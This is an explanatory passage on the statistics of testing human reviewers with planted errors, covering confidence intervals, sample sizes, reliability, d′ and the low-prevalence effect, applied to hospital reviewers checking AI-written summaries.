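The hospital reviewer caught 60 of 100 seeds. The standard formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a 95% interval of 50.4% to 69.6%. The exact Clopper-Pearson method gives almost the same interval, 49.7% to 69.7%. Its lower end is the true catch rate at which she would have a 2.5% chance of catching 60 or more, and its upper end is the rate at which she would have a 2.5% chance of catching 60 or fewer.

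In small tests, the standard formula and the exact method give noticeably different intervals. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, the standard formula gives 77% to 103%, although a catch rate can't exceed 100%, while the exact interval is 68% to 99%. If the reviewer catches all 20, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that the reviewer never misses an error.

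Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. They studied tests of language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any series of hits and misses. In simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For 18 hits out of 20, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. Standard statistics software calculates all three.

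Testers should also check whether an interval is one-sided or two-sided. For 29 catches out of 29, software that reports a two-sided exact 95% interval gives a lower bound of 88%, because it allots half of the 5% error probability to each side. The 29-seed rule gives a lower bound of 90% because it allots the full 5% to the lower side.

### Comparing two detection rates

Suppose the hospital redesigns its review screen and hopes that detection will rise from 80% to 90%. Both measurements now vary by chance, so the comparison needs more seeds than either estimate would on its own. Testers usually choose enough to give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference that really exists, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't. The number for each group is

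*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*H*₁(1 − *H*₁) + *H*₂(1 − *H*₂)] ÷ (*H*₁ − *H*₂)²

With rates of 80% and 90%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 seeds before the change and 200 after. A reviewer who gets 20 seeds a month would need ten months for each group. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 seeds per group. With only 50 seeds per group, the hospital would have about a 30% chance of detecting the 10-point improvement and might wrongly conclude that the new screen had no effect.

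*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this calculation and a simulation for when both models answer the same items. Sharing items often reduces the number needed, because both models then face the same hard items. A hospital can likewise give two reviewers the same seeded errors. Reusing the errors to test one reviewer before and after a change is less reliable, because she may remember them.

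Comparing many reviewers also makes false differences more likely. Twenty reviewers form 190 pairs, so if all 20 were equally good, a 5% error risk per pair would produce nine or ten false differences on average. *evalci* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence for every comparison, including any the analyst might not have planned to report.

### Many seeds for the same reviewer

The formulas so far assume that every trial is independent, which is wrong when a few people each see many seeds. If 20 reviewers each see 50 seeds, the test has 1,000 results, but careful reviewers tend to catch more of their seeds than careless ones do. Each person's later results therefore partly repeat what the earlier ones showed.

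Statisticians measure the overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. Each result overlaps with the *m* − 1 others from the same person, which multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 50 seeds per reviewer and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 results give about as much information as 290 independent ones. If the average detection rate is 80%, the margin of error grows from 2.5 points to 4.6. At this average, even a ρ of 0.05 means that the reviewers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points.

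Spreading the same 1,000 seeds over 50 reviewers would make them equivalent to about 510 independent results, and over 100 reviewers about 690. Giving the original 20 people more seeds helps much less, because their results can never be equivalent to more than 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 independent ones. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains the extreme case for medical surveys, where everyone in a cluster gives identical results and measuring more than one of them adds nothing. Driving experiments that surprise each participant with a single failure avoid the problem, since *m* is 1.

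A tester has to estimate ρ from earlier results or a pilot. In cluster-randomised studies most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. At 0.20, the 1,000 results would give only as much information as 93 independent ones. Even a very small ρ matters when each person contributes a lot of data. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which a ρ of 0.01 adds 4% to the standard error with ten observations per cluster but more than triples it with 1,000. Software can adjust standard errors for clustering, but Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests the adjusted confidence intervals still contained the true value less often than they should.

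The correction applies to claims about reviewers in general, including future hires. If the hospital cares only about these 20 people, it has tested all of them, so differences between them add no sampling error. Results can also cluster by seed. If all 20 reviewers see the same 50 seeds, most of them may miss a hard one, so the result is better evidence about those 50 seeds than about errors in general.

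Aerospace studies have differed in how many flaws and how many inspectors they use. According to Parker and colleagues, the 1973 study by Bishop from which NASA derived several of its standard crack sizes had 420 cracks but only five to seven inspectors for each inspection method. In data from a US Air Force study nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel", 98 inspectors examined 52 flaws. NASA now recommends at least ten inspectors, since differences between people may matter as much as differences between cracks, and adding an inspector costs little compared with making and measuring specimens.

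### A separate sample for each error class

Suppose the hospital plants 180 wrong doses and 20 missing allergies, and the reviewer catches 171 of the wrong doses and none of the missing allergies. Her pooled detection rate is 171 out of 200, or 85.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 90%. Her rate for wrong doses is 95%. Her rate for missing allergies is probably below 14%, according to the zero-miss calculation applied to catches instead of misses. A larger test with the same mix would make the pooled figure more precise, but that figure still wouldn't show the difference between the two types of error.

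Pooling also invalidates the formulas, because they assume that every seed in a sample has the same chance of being caught. Bishop had too few cracks of any one size, so he grouped different sizes together. In one group for an eddy-current inspector, the cracks ranged from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. The deep cracks were easy to find and raised the group's detection rate, which he then assigned to the smallest crack in the group.

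Parker and colleagues reanalysed Bishop's data with modern methods and found that most of his estimates of the crack sizes inspectors could reliably find were too optimistic. For X-ray inspection, Bishop had estimated that an average inspector could reliably find cracks 61% of the way through the metal, and the new estimate was 70%. The depth that 95% of inspectors should reliably find rose from 70% to 83%.

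A tester who wants to show 90% detection for each class therefore needs 29 seeds per class, even if the reviewer misses none. Litvak's 62 types of error would take 1,798 seeds. Few organisations can plant that many, so most have to choose the classes where a missed error does the most harm and make no claim about the rest.

If errors within a class differ mainly in size, a tester can use fewer seeded errors by fitting a curve of detection against size. NASA's guidance calls for about 60 cracks, ranging from sizes inspectors almost never find to sizes they almost always find, with about half in the range where hits and misses overlap. The hospital could seed doses ranging from slightly too high to ten times too high, and estimate how large an error must be for reviewers to catch it 90% of the time. The curve would not apply to invented allergies, which can't be measured on that scale.

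NASA also recommends including at least 60 uncracked sites, on which an inspector who reports only whether a crack is present should raise no false alarms. It treats no false alarms on 60 sites as evidence of a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but with only 50% confidence. At 95% confidence, by the rule of three, the same result shows only that the rate is below 5%.

### Ranking individual reviewers

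A test can estimate a group's average catch rate precisely even when its scores for individual members are nearly useless. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the exact confidence interval for their catch rate is 66% to 90%. Whether such scores can still identify the weaker reviewers depends on how much the reviewers truly differ.

Psychologists call this property reliability. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, define it as the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between people. It runs from 0, where scores are pure noise, to 1. They recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. If someone could be sent to retraining or lose their job because of a score, reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

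The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

*r*₂ = *k r*₁ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁]

Suppose a test with 20 seeds has a reliability of 0.4. With 100 seeds, *k* is 5, and the reliability rises to 2 ÷ 2.6 = 0.77. Reaching 0.8 takes 120 seeds, and reaching 0.9 takes 270, more than twice as many. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted real airport data well, and that screeners needed about 100 planted images each to reach a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough.

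Differences between reviewers make a group average less certain but individual scores more reliable. A score based on a single seed has a reliability of ρ. For the 20 reviewers with ρ = 0.05, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 2.5 ÷ 3.45 = 0.72 after 50 seeds, where 3.45 is the design effect. Each reviewer would need 76 seeds for a reliability of 0.8 and 171 for 0.9.

Now take another hospital whose reviewers also average 80%, but whose true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points instead of 9. After 50 seeds, each person's score has a standard error of just under 6 points at both hospitals, but reliability at the second is about 0.11. Its lowest scorers are mostly unlucky, so retraining them would accomplish little. The second hospital would need about 1,600 seeds per person to reach a reliability of 0.8.

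An easy test has a similar effect, because scores differ little when nearly everyone gets close to 100%. A manager deciding how far to trust one person's score should therefore look at its standard error, which is the standard deviation of all the scores multiplied by √(1 − *r*). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error is 5.5 points and the 95% margin is almost 11.

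### The standard error of d′

Sensitivity depends on both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so its uncertainty has two parts. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, examines the usual approximation, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967:

(standard error of d′)² ≈ *H*(1 − *H*) ÷ [*E* φ(z(*H*))²] + *F*(1 − *F*) ÷ [*C* φ(z(*F*))²]

Here *E* is the number of seeded errors, *C* is the number of clean cases, and φ is the height of the normal curve at the position in brackets. For a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, 100 errors and 100 clean cases give a variance of 0.016 + 0.045 ≈ 0.060, and so a standard error of about 0.25. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the clean cases, because only about five of them produce a false alarm and one more or fewer changes z(*F*) considerably. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 cuts the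 standard error to 0.16, while adding 300 seeded errors instead cuts it only to 0.22. Clean cases are also often easier to prepare than convincing errors.

Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 cases of each kind, squared d′ has a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish the unaided staff's 2.71 in their illustration from the 8.56 needed for 90% detection. It is not precise enough to detect the 0.37 that the staff lose in one period without practice, so measuring skill decay requires more cases, longer intervals or results pooled across people.

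The hospital reviewer had 60 hits in 100 and 4 false alarms in 400, so her d′ of 2.58 has a standard error of about 0.23 and a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 3.0.

Miller found that intervals based on the approximation are quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind, though 100 to 200 are needed when d′ is between 2 and 3. In smaller tests a reviewer often raises no false alarms, which leaves d′ undefined. If the hospital reviewer had seen only 100 clean cases, this would have happened about 37% of the time. Testers usually replace the zero with a small number such as half a false alarm, but the choice is arbitrary and can determine the result. With eight trials of each kind, the highest possible d′ is 3.1 if the tester substitutes 0.5 and 8.4 if they substitute 0.0001.

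The bias also depends on test length. Miller simulated people with identical sensitivity, giving half of them 20 trials of each kind and the other half 80. The group with the shorter test appeared significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the simulated experiments, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%. A hospital that compares d′ between reviewers should give them the same number of cases.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

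These calculations measure sampling error, the difference between the result of one test and the average of many tests with the same kinds of seeds. They don't account for differences between seeds and natural errors. With 10,000 independent seeds, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, even if the same reviewers catch only 60% of natural errors.

Bishop's study also had this problem. The manufacturers had chemically etched all the specimens before the inspections he reported, which made many of the cracks visible to the naked eye. Inspectors normally etch parts before testing them with dye, but not necessarily before X-ray or eddy-current tests, so the results for those two methods may not hold for ordinary parts. Adding more etched cracks to the 420 would not have revealed any such difference.

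## Why reviewers miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Planting errors makes errors more common than usual, so the detection rate can be misleadingly high even if the planted errors are perfect copies of natural ones.

### The founding experiment

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers whether cluttered images contained a tool. The objects in the images overlapped, much as they do in an X-ray of a suitcase. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, as Fleck and Mitroff recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, so they had become more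 reluctant to report a tool, whether or not one was there.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later review from the same group, explains why they tested untrained volunteers. Measuring misses at low prevalence took 2,000 images, and a radiologist reads that many cases in a year, not in an afternoon. At 1% prevalence, 2,000 images supply only 20 targets. (The review gives the low prevalence as 2%, which would make it 40.)

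Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for road hazards.

### What the pooled experiments show

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared visual search performance at low target prevalence (1% to 30%) with performance at medium prevalence (40% to 60%). The paper reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

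The criterion was much higher at low prevalence, with a *g* of −1.80 and a 95% interval of −2.14 to −1.46. (The sign is negative because the low-prevalence value was subtracted from the medium one.) Sensitivity hardly differed, with a *g* of 0.13 and an interval of −0.11 to 0.37. On average, people could tell targets from non-targets about equally well at both rates, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare.

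A *g* of −1.80 means that *c* rises by 1.80 standard deviations. If people's criteria have a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, *c* rises by 0.72.

The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results and researchers don't submit weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely cause. They also note that the range they predict for future studies, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely below zero. But they calculated that range from the same published studies, so any publication bias would have shifted it too. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

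The finding on sensitivity also has a technical weakness. When a participant raised no false alarms and the raw data were available, Caruso and colleagues replaced the zero with half a false alarm. This gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5% if the participant saw 100 target-free images and 0.05% if they saw 1,000. Low-prevalence conditions contain more target-free images, so a participant with no false alarms gets a higher d′ there, by 0.7 in this example. Perfect hit rates distort d′ in the opposite direction. The net effect on the average is unclear, but a modest loss of sensitivity at low prevalence could be hard to detect in these data.

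### How a stricter cut-off produces misses

A change in the criterion alone can produce miss rates like those reported in 2005. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a criterion at the midpoint (*c* = 0) misses 11% of errors and wrongly flags 11% of good items. If *c* rises to 0.75, she misses 31% of errors and wrongly flags only 2% of good items, even though her ability to recognise an error is unchanged.

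The stricter cut-off can also be the sensible one. An ideal observer, in signal detection theory, is someone who uses the available evidence to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. Their criterion is

*c* = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

where *p* is the prevalence. If half of the items contain errors and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the logarithm is zero and so is *c*. At 1% prevalence, with equal costs, *c* is ln(99) ÷ 2.5 = 1.84. The table gives the results for 10,000 items, of which 100 contain an error.

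| Criterion | Errors missed | Good items flagged | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 11 | 1,046 | 1,057 |
| *c* = 0.75 | 31 | 225 | 256 |
| *c* = 1.84 (ideal at equal costs) | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |

So an ideal observer who counts every mistake equally would miss about 72% of the errors. The volunteers in 2005 did better, missing 30%. Part of the low-prevalence effect is therefore a rational response to how people weigh misses against false alarms, and that weighting may be wrong for the job. Wolfe's group points out in its review that in cancer screening, fewer false positives do not easily make up for more missed cancers.

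The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for someone's cut-off to be ideal. At 1% prevalence, a *c* of 0.75 is ideal if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital reviewer had a *c* of 1.04 and a d′ of 2.58, and her system made errors in about 1.7% of summaries. At that prevalence, her cut-off would be ideal if a missed error were only four times as bad as an unnecessary return. If the errors include wrong doses, the hospital would presumably put the ratio much higher.

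Two findings support this account. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that people make more false alarms and fewer misses when targets are very common, a reversal the formula also predicts. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence pulled in opposite directions, prevalence had the stronger influence.

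Telling people that misses are serious may do little to prevent them. Fleck and Mitroff asked participants to treat tools as dangerous items at an airport and warned them against answering "no" automatically. Participants who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rare tools.

### Giving up the search too early

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that people set two thresholds when they search an image. One is the amount of evidence they need before they call something a target, which corresponds to the criterion. The other is how long they search before they give up and answer "no". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and stop sooner.

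Eye tracking can show whether a person who missed a target ever looked at it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which targets appeared in 10% of displays. Participants had never looked at the target in 76% of the misses, and in the rest they had looked straight at it and rejected it.

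Patient searchers also do better. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a letter T among 23 similar shapes. When 10% of displays contained a T, the time a student took before answering that there was no T correlated at 0.79 with accuracy, measured as hits minus false alarms. Students' accuracy at 10% prevalence also correlated at 0.67 with their accuracy at 50%. A test with many targets therefore partly predicts who will do well when targets are rare, but the two rankings will differ.

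A reviewer who stops early can look like one who has become less skilled and more reluctant to flag errors. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a *c* of 0 begins approving half of her items unread. She now catches 45% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good items, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 0.9. Her skill on the items she reads has not changed, and telling her to flag more readily would not help her catch errors in the items she doesn't read.

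Slowing people down does not reliably reduce misses. Wolfe and colleagues gave participants "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that participants may have waited before starting to search, or that watching the clock may have distracted them.

### Slips of the hand

Fleck and Mitroff proposed a different explanation. After hundreds of "no" answers, people may see the target but press "no" out of habit before they can stop themselves. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for a tool among photographs of toys, birds, clothing and food. Ten of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display.

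| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with key, before corrections | Missed, with key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

About 94% of the corrections were for missed tools. The participants without the key also slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody told them about the miss, which suggests that some of them knew. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves.

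That conclusion was too strong. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% in the group with the key, and a test of ten people could easily fail to detect a real increase of that size. Peltier and Becker report that neither their laboratory nor Wolfe's could reproduce the result, and that Mitroff himself later published evidence of a low-prevalence effect.

Slips are more likely in fast work. The participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explain radiologists' misses. A doctor who checks a clinical summary against the notes works more like the radiologist, while someone who approves each of an AI agent's requests with a keystroke works more like the participants and would benefit more from an undo button.

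### Mind wandering

Long runs of items with nothing wrong are boring. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether boredom explains the misses. They analysed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 people and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

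Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity causes misses by making minds wander, and that it also has some direct effect. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. For displays with a target, the best-fitting statistical model included mind wandering but not prevalence, which would imply that rarity has no direct effect. The researchers still infer one because the best model often fitted only slightly better than the others, and because two decades of research support it.

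Mind wandering alone cannot explain the low-prevalence effect. It made people worse on displays with and without targets, so it raised both misses and false alarms, whereas the low-prevalence effect raises misses but reduces false alarms.

The experiment assigned people to a prevalence level but could not control whether their minds wandered. Reports of mind wandering were clearly more common at low prevalence only after displays that contained a target, though nobody could know beforehand which displays those would be. Perhaps people who had just found a target assumed they had been concentrating, while people who had missed one did not. In that case, some misses led to the reports of mind wandering, rather than mind wandering causing those misses.

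### Moving displays and rare classes

Some overseers watch a continuous stream, such as a sonar screen or a video feed, and never report that a target is absent. If most misses happened because people gave up searching too early, the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker for these overseers. Becker and colleagues tested this with 24 letter-like shapes that either stayed still or drifted across the screen. People watching the moving shapes pressed a key only when they saw a target.

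Across both kinds of display, the 193 participants detected 48.4% of targets that appeared 40% of the time and 43.5% of targets that appeared 10% of the time. This effect did not differ significantly between still and moving displays, and the researchers concluded that it was about the same in both. But their figures imply a margin of error of around 8 points on that comparison, larger than the 4.9-point effect. The experiment therefore shows that rarity can matter when there is no trial to quit, but not that it matters as much as when there is one.

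Their explanation is that people first take in a scene at a glance and then inspect only the items that stand out enough to pass an "activation threshold". Rarity would raise this threshold, so people would inspect fewer items. However, they did not track eye movements, so they cannot rule out that some participants, who took part at home, looked away from the screen.

Their second experiment is more relevant to seeded tests. Half of the displays contained a target, with one kind appearing in 40% of displays and the other in 10%. People detected 41.4% of the common kind and 36.8% of the rare kind, so they missed more of the rare kind even though targets overall were frequent. A hospital that plants many wrong doses might therefore leave its reviewers no better at noticing a missing allergy.

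One kind of error can be far rarer than errors overall. Mitroff and Biggs report in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it. They studied millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. Of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 each turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these, compared with 92% of items that turned up more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

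A given type of error in AI output could easily be this rare. If 5% of outputs contain an error and the errors are split evenly among 62 types, the number on Litvak's list, each type appears in about 0.08% of outputs.

### Feedback and the opposite effect

People can adjust to rarity only if they have some idea how rare targets are. One way they learn this is from feedback after each answer on whether it was right. When targets are rare, they learn from nearly all of this feedback that there was nothing to find.

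Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. This result is fragile by itself because the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, and it was one of two significant results among 24 regressions, where chance alone would produce about one. Feedback at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

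Experiments that varied feedback within one task are more persuasive. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) had people watch for hazards in moving road scenes. Caruso and colleagues report that rare hazards produced the low-prevalence effect only when participants received feedback. They describe the same pattern in a face-matching task and in experiments by Lyu and colleagues (2025), in which novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells.

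False feedback about misses can make people more willing to report a target. Schwark and colleagues (2012) told participants that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly answered "no". The participants then found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues (2025) exaggerated the number of misses in their feedback, and participants became too ready to report cancer.

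Reviewers can also miss rare targets more often without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and misses rose from 10% when tools were frequent to 31% when they were rare. However, they announced before each set of trials whether tools would be frequent or rare, so participants already knew what they would have learned from feedback.

Without either source of information, people sometimes drift in the opposite direction, widening their idea of the target to include things they would earlier have let pass. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purplish dots blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject harmless research proposals when unethical ones became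 rare.

Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that as targets became rare, people widened the category if they got no feedback and narrowed it if they did. One explanation for the widening is that people who keep answering "no", and never hear whether they were right, start to doubt their own standard. In visual search, withholding feedback has mostly weakened or removed the low-prevalence effect, and has seldom led people to widen the category.

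If concept change did occur among reviewers, an organisation could misread its own records. Suppose a hospital's AI system improves from 50 bad summaries in 1,000 to 10, while its reviewer starts rejecting summaries for clumsy phrasing. Her rejection rate might stay the same, and the hospital would see no sign of either change.

### From pictures to text, code and logs

Caruso and colleagues pooled experiments that used medical images, simulated baggage, everyday objects, shapes or letters. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, which is close to the published error rates for AI-written clinical summaries. A deliberate back door in an AI agent's code would presumably be much rarer, but few of the experiments tested rates below 1%.

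Reviewing also differs from these tasks in that participants usually know what the target looks like, while a reviewer has to find anything that is wrong. *How did I miss that?*, a study of incidental findings in radiology, suggests that rarity causes more misses when searchers don't know exactly what the target looks like. Participants looked for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were a quarter as common as the specific ones, participants missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific ones. The gap closed only when category targets were four times as common.

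Reading a text also doesn't always reveal its errors, so the hospital reviewer has to compare each summary with the notes. A reviewer who gave up early would then check fewer claims. We can't tell from eye movements over pictures how much people cut back on such checks when errors are rare. If reviewers do cut back, the arithmetic for unread items applies, and their measured sensitivity would fall along with their willingness to flag.

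Feedback also differs between jobs. A programmer may learn within minutes that a change broke something, but a doctor may never learn that a summary was wrong. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where people get little. Of these materials, the research proposals in Levari's experiment are the closest to a reviewer's work, and people became more likely to reject a given proposal when unethical ones became rare. But whether a proposal is ethical is a matter of degree, unlike whether a dose is correct. Reviewers may be more likely to widen their idea of an error when they look for "misleading" or "unsafe" output than when they check facts.

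A hospital could measure the effect of rarity on its own reviewers by planting the same class of error at two rates. The smaller the effect, the more seeds it would need. If detection fell from 93% to 70%, as in the 2005 experiment, about 41 seeds at each rate would give 80% power. At 20 seeds a month, the low-rate half of the test would take about two months. If the difference were as small as in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the hospital would need about 1,600 seeds at each rate, and the low-rate half would take almost seven years.

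## How planted targets change the reviewer's performance

Because seeds make errors less rare, reviewers may catch a larger share of errors during a test than they would without it.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether expert mammographers miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 cancers into normal screening, where cancer stayed rare. They also used the same cases in a session where half the cases were cancers. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary of the study. A clinic that relied on the session would have put its detection rate at 88% instead of 70%. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, since readers in an experimental session know that no patient depends on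 their answers.

Seeding ordinary work changes prevalence much less. The hospital reviewer sees about 17 natural errors in 1,000 summaries a month, and adding 20 seeds and 80 clean cases raises the share with errors from 1.7% to 3.4%. If she adjusted her criterion as an ideal observer would, the seeds would lower it by 0.27. She would then detect about 49% of errors in unseeded work, compared with the 60% measured with seeds.

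The true difference could be much smaller. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, and with the standard deviation of 0.4 from the earlier example, her detection rate without planted errors would be about 59%. But the experiments they pooled compared prevalences at least 25 points apart, so nobody knows whether the same slope applies to a difference of 1.7 points.

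### A burst of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to use the effect to reduce misses. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. Among these images the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 more. In the bursts, half of the images contained a target and volunteers got feedback.

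Volunteers missed about as small a share of targets in the low-prevalence stretches as in the bursts, if not smaller. They also raised more false alarms, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to report a target. The bursts meant searching 40% more images, with 200 planted targets for only 20 real ones.

Caruso and colleagues attribute the carry-over to the feedback. Volunteers received feedback only during the bursts, so they used the bursts to judge how common targets were and kept expecting targets afterwards.

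Two later studies used bursts with professionals, one with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, and the other with newly trained airport screeners. According to Chen and Howe, the bursts improved d′ and lowered the criterion in both studies. The screeners checked five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they detected more in that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

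### Scattering the planted targets

A burst takes people away from real work for a while. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Mark Becker and three colleagues tested whether single planted targets, which they call probes, would work as well as a burst when scattered through the task.

In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among offset Ls. Everyone completed a block of 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. They also completed a similar block with 50 extra displays. For 52 students, the extra displays came in a burst halfway through, and half of these displays contained a T. For the other 50 students, the extra displays came at random points, and all of them contained a T. After responding to each extra display, students learned whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked the T if there was one.

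The researchers scored only the ordinary displays. Students found more of the Ts in the block with extras, and the benefit did not differ detectably between bursts and probes. Students also took longer to answer that there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. Planting may therefore slow ordinary work as well as add items to it.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets that nobody plants. 160 students searched for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 probes and varied how many showed each target. The table gives the average gain in detection on ordinary displays, divided by the standard deviation of the students' individual gains.

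| Share of probes showing the target | Share of all displays with that target | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Performance did not improve on a target that never appeared in a probe. Adding the probes also made that target a smaller share of all displays. The 95% interval for the change in performance runs from about −0.40 to 0.08, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a moderate loss.

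### Where people looked

The third experiment used eye tracking to find out why probes help. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 items, and 80% of the probes showed one target and 20% the other. Detection on ordinary displays rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them.

Most of the gain came from targets that students would otherwise never have looked at. Students missed a target without looking at it in 17.8% of the displays with a target when there were no probes, and in 12.5% with probes. They were about as likely in both cases to look at a target and reject it. They also did not search longer with probes. Before correctly answering that there was no target, they looked at an average of 16.8 items with probes and 16.5 without.

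The probes changed the order in which students looked at the items. When most probes showed an O, students looked first at the Qs, which resemble it, and this preference lasted for about the first 12 items they looked at. The researchers conclude that probes help mainly by guiding attention towards features of the planted targets. They don't rule out that longer searches also help, since students took longer to answer "no" in the other three experiments.

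The evidence that probes leave the criterion unchanged is weaker. False alarms did not rise significantly in any of the four experiments, but there were too few for the researchers to calculate d′ or *c*. A lower criterion could explain the whole rise in hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6% while raising a false-alarm rate of 1% only to 1.8%. That increase is about one extra false alarm per student in 120 displays without a target, which a test of 32 people could easily miss.

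### Whether feedback is necessary

The fourth experiment is the closest to a blind test. In it, 81 students saw the same 80/20 mix of probes, but only some of the students got feedback. To the others, probes looked exactly like ordinary displays.

Across both groups, detection of the frequently planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback had no detectable effect on the gain. Hiding the planted targets and withholding the results therefore don't stop a test from changing the performance it measures.

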